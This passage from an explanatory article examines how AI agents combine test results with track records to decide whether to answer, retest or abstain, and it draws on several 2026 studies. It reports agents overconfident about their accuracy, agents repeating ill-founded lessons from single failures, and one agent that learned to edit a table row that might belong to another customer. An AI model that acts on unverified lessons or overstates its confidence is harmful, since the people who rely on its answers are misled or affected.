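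A second, independent test with the same error rates would recover most of them. About 542 right answers and 16 wrong ones would pass both tests, for a score of 398, so testing again would be better than abstaining.

The test in this example catches 80% of wrong answers, more than many tests that need little compute. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes checks that run while a model reasons, without calling another model. They found a violation in 22% to 72% of wrong answers, depending on the model. The next table assumes that such checks still pass 95% of right answers.

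| Share of wrong answers caught | After a pass, 60% record | After a pass, 90% record |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 65% | 92% |
| 72% | 84% | 97% |
| 80% | 88% | 98% |

With the weakest test, a pass adds only two points to the 90% record, so the system would be relying almost entirely on history.

A fitted formula can combine several weak signals of whether an answer is right. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) tested this on 100 graded answers, 62 of which were right. Its seven signals included agreement among four samples, agreement with a verifier's choice and response length. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.833, and 47 of the 50 highest-ranked answers were right. Only six of the next 25 were right, compared with nine of the last 25. The score therefore separated a reliable half from an unreliable half but didn't rank answers usefully within the unreliable half. According to the paper,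 the formula was fitted and assessed on the same 100 answers, so the result must be confirmed on new data.

### What can make the estimate wrong

The success rate taken from a record is only an estimate, and the arithmetic does not account for its uncertainty. The margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way for 12 successes in 20 attempts, and about seven for 120 in 200.

| Record | Plausible success rate | Chance of being right after a pass |
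|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 39% to 81% | 75% to 95% |
| 120 of 200 | 53% to 67% | 84% to 91% |

For the example test, a pass reaches the 90% threshold only if the true success rate is at least 65.5%. Twenty cases are far too few to establish whether the rate is that high, but 200 are nearly enough. The test's error rates are also uncertain. If four of 20 recorded failures passed the test, the true share of failures that would pass could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%.

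Written lessons don't show this uncertainty, because a lesson from one failure reads much like a lesson from a hundred. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 current models a choice between two tools with long track records. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%, but the better tool had failed by chance in the previous run. When a model read a lesson it had written about that failure, it chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note. It could see the full track record in both cases.

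Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, accounted for most of the effect, which was small or absent in the Claude 5.5 and GPT-6 models tested. The rate fell to 3.1% when the writer received the same instruction after successes and failures and was allowed to conclude that nothing needed to change. The tasks were invented and used a single stored lesson, so the results don't show how often real agents make this mistake.

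A long record can still mislead if it groups the wrong tasks together. Suppose a model gets 90% of date questions right overall, but 97.5% of the four-fifths that involve simple counting and only 60% of the fifth that involve public holidays. When an answer passes the test, an estimate based on the combined record puts its chance of being right at 98%, but the correct figure for holiday questions is 88%. Splitting the record by task fixes this but leaves fewer cases in each group. If a record of 200 cases covers ten kinds of task equally, each kind has only 20, and the margin of error is again about 21 points.

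Similar wording is a poor guide to which tasks belong together. *Learning When to Remember* (Iscan, 2026) describes a coding agent that kept applying old fixes to new errors. A wrong software environment and a wrong search path both produced the same missing-module message but needed different repairs. Iscan's controller compares commands, file paths and past outcomes as well as the error message, and it can run without using any memory. Its scoring penalises a wrong memory twice as heavily as it rewards a verified fix. It made no harmful matches in a test of 200 cases, but the test replayed stored cases without a working agent.

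Some tasks combine two areas. Wang found that every model's average confidence on such tasks exceeded 73%, but no model got more than 54% of them right. A record with a separate success rate for each area would not show this unless it also tracked the combinations.

Wrong labels affect a success rate more than they affect advice. *ReasoningBank* used a judge that was right about success or failure only 72.7% of the time, but found similar performance with simulated judges that were between 70% and 90% accurate. However, if a judge recognises every success but also marks 30% of failures as successes, a true success rate of 60% appears as 72%. An answer that passes the test then seems 92% likely to be correct instead of 88%, and the system releases answers that lose 150 points per 1,000 tasks.

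Agents tend to imitate the experiences they retrieve, so a bad entry can lead to more bad entries. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that selectively adding and deleting entries raised performance by an average of 10 points. *MemGuard* (2026) stores a verifier's verdict with each memory. In one case, an agent had concluded from a failed task that it should edit the first row of a table after searching for a customer. The row order could change, so the first row could belong to someone else. Repeated checks gave conflicting results about whether the task had succeeded, and the system withheld the lesson.

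More reviewers don't necessarily solve the problem. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) requires two models to approve each lesson, but acknowledges that both can be wrong because they examine old evidence without testing the lesson.

Even accurate entries go out of date when the model changes. Suppose a new version raises success on the harder tasks from 60% to 80%. An answer that passes the test would now have a 95% chance of being correct, but the system still calculates 88% from the old record, so it continues to abstain. Unless someone grades the withheld answers, the record will never reflect the improvement. An update that makes a model worse at something is more dangerous, because the system keeps relying on the old, higher success rate. The test's error rates may also change, since a more capable model's remaining mistakes tend to be more plausible.

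A program can give older entries less weight, as Wang and colleagues do when their system chooses what kind of advice to write. But if each entry counts for 10% less than the one after it, even an endless record carries only as much information as 19 equally weighted cases. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) instead uses signs such as a stored claim's age, source and consistency to estimate the chance that it is wrong. It also considers the consequences of acting on the claim, such as sending something to the wrong person.

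The record doesn't help with a new kind of task. Yang's method sensibly starts with one success and one failure, which gives a success rate of 50%. Passing the test then raises the estimated chance that the answer is correct to 83%, and the system abstains or tests again. But this works only if the system recognises that the task is new, and a search for similar cases always returns something. Requiring a minimum level of similarity would help, although a new failure can also occur on a task that looks entirely familiar. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) fits a confidence rule to one set of trivia questions and applies it unchanged to another, and cautions that no guarantee about the rule's error rate carries over to the second set.

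### What a usable record contains

These problems determine what each entry should include.

| Information in each entry | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The full task, with labels for its kind | Regrouping old cases when a category turns out to be too broad |
| The answer, the model's confidence and every test result | Measuring how often each test passes right and wrong answers |
| The true outcome, and who or what established it | Giving verified outcomes more weight than the model's own reports |
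| The model version, instructions, tools and date | Separating current evidence from old evidence |
| Whether the system answered, retried or abstained | Finding the kinds of task on which it no longer collects results |

In the last item, somebody needs to mark a sample of the withheld answers, which can be slow. If a person marks one in 20, the system has to withhold 4,000 answers of one kind before it has the 200 marked cases needed to reduce the margin to seven points.

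Failure records are easiest to keep for narrow, mechanical faults. *COVE* (2026) stores errors such as output that another program cannot read, along with the type of request, the fix that worked and its success rate. If that rate is above 50%, it adds the fix to the prompt for similar requests. Together with a scan for missing instructions, this raised the share of readable output from 0% to 100% on prompts that had previously failed. With faults like these, a program can label every outcome immediately, similar requests fail in similar ways, and a wrong guess about the fix does little harm. Few of these conditions hold for a mistaken step in a long argument.
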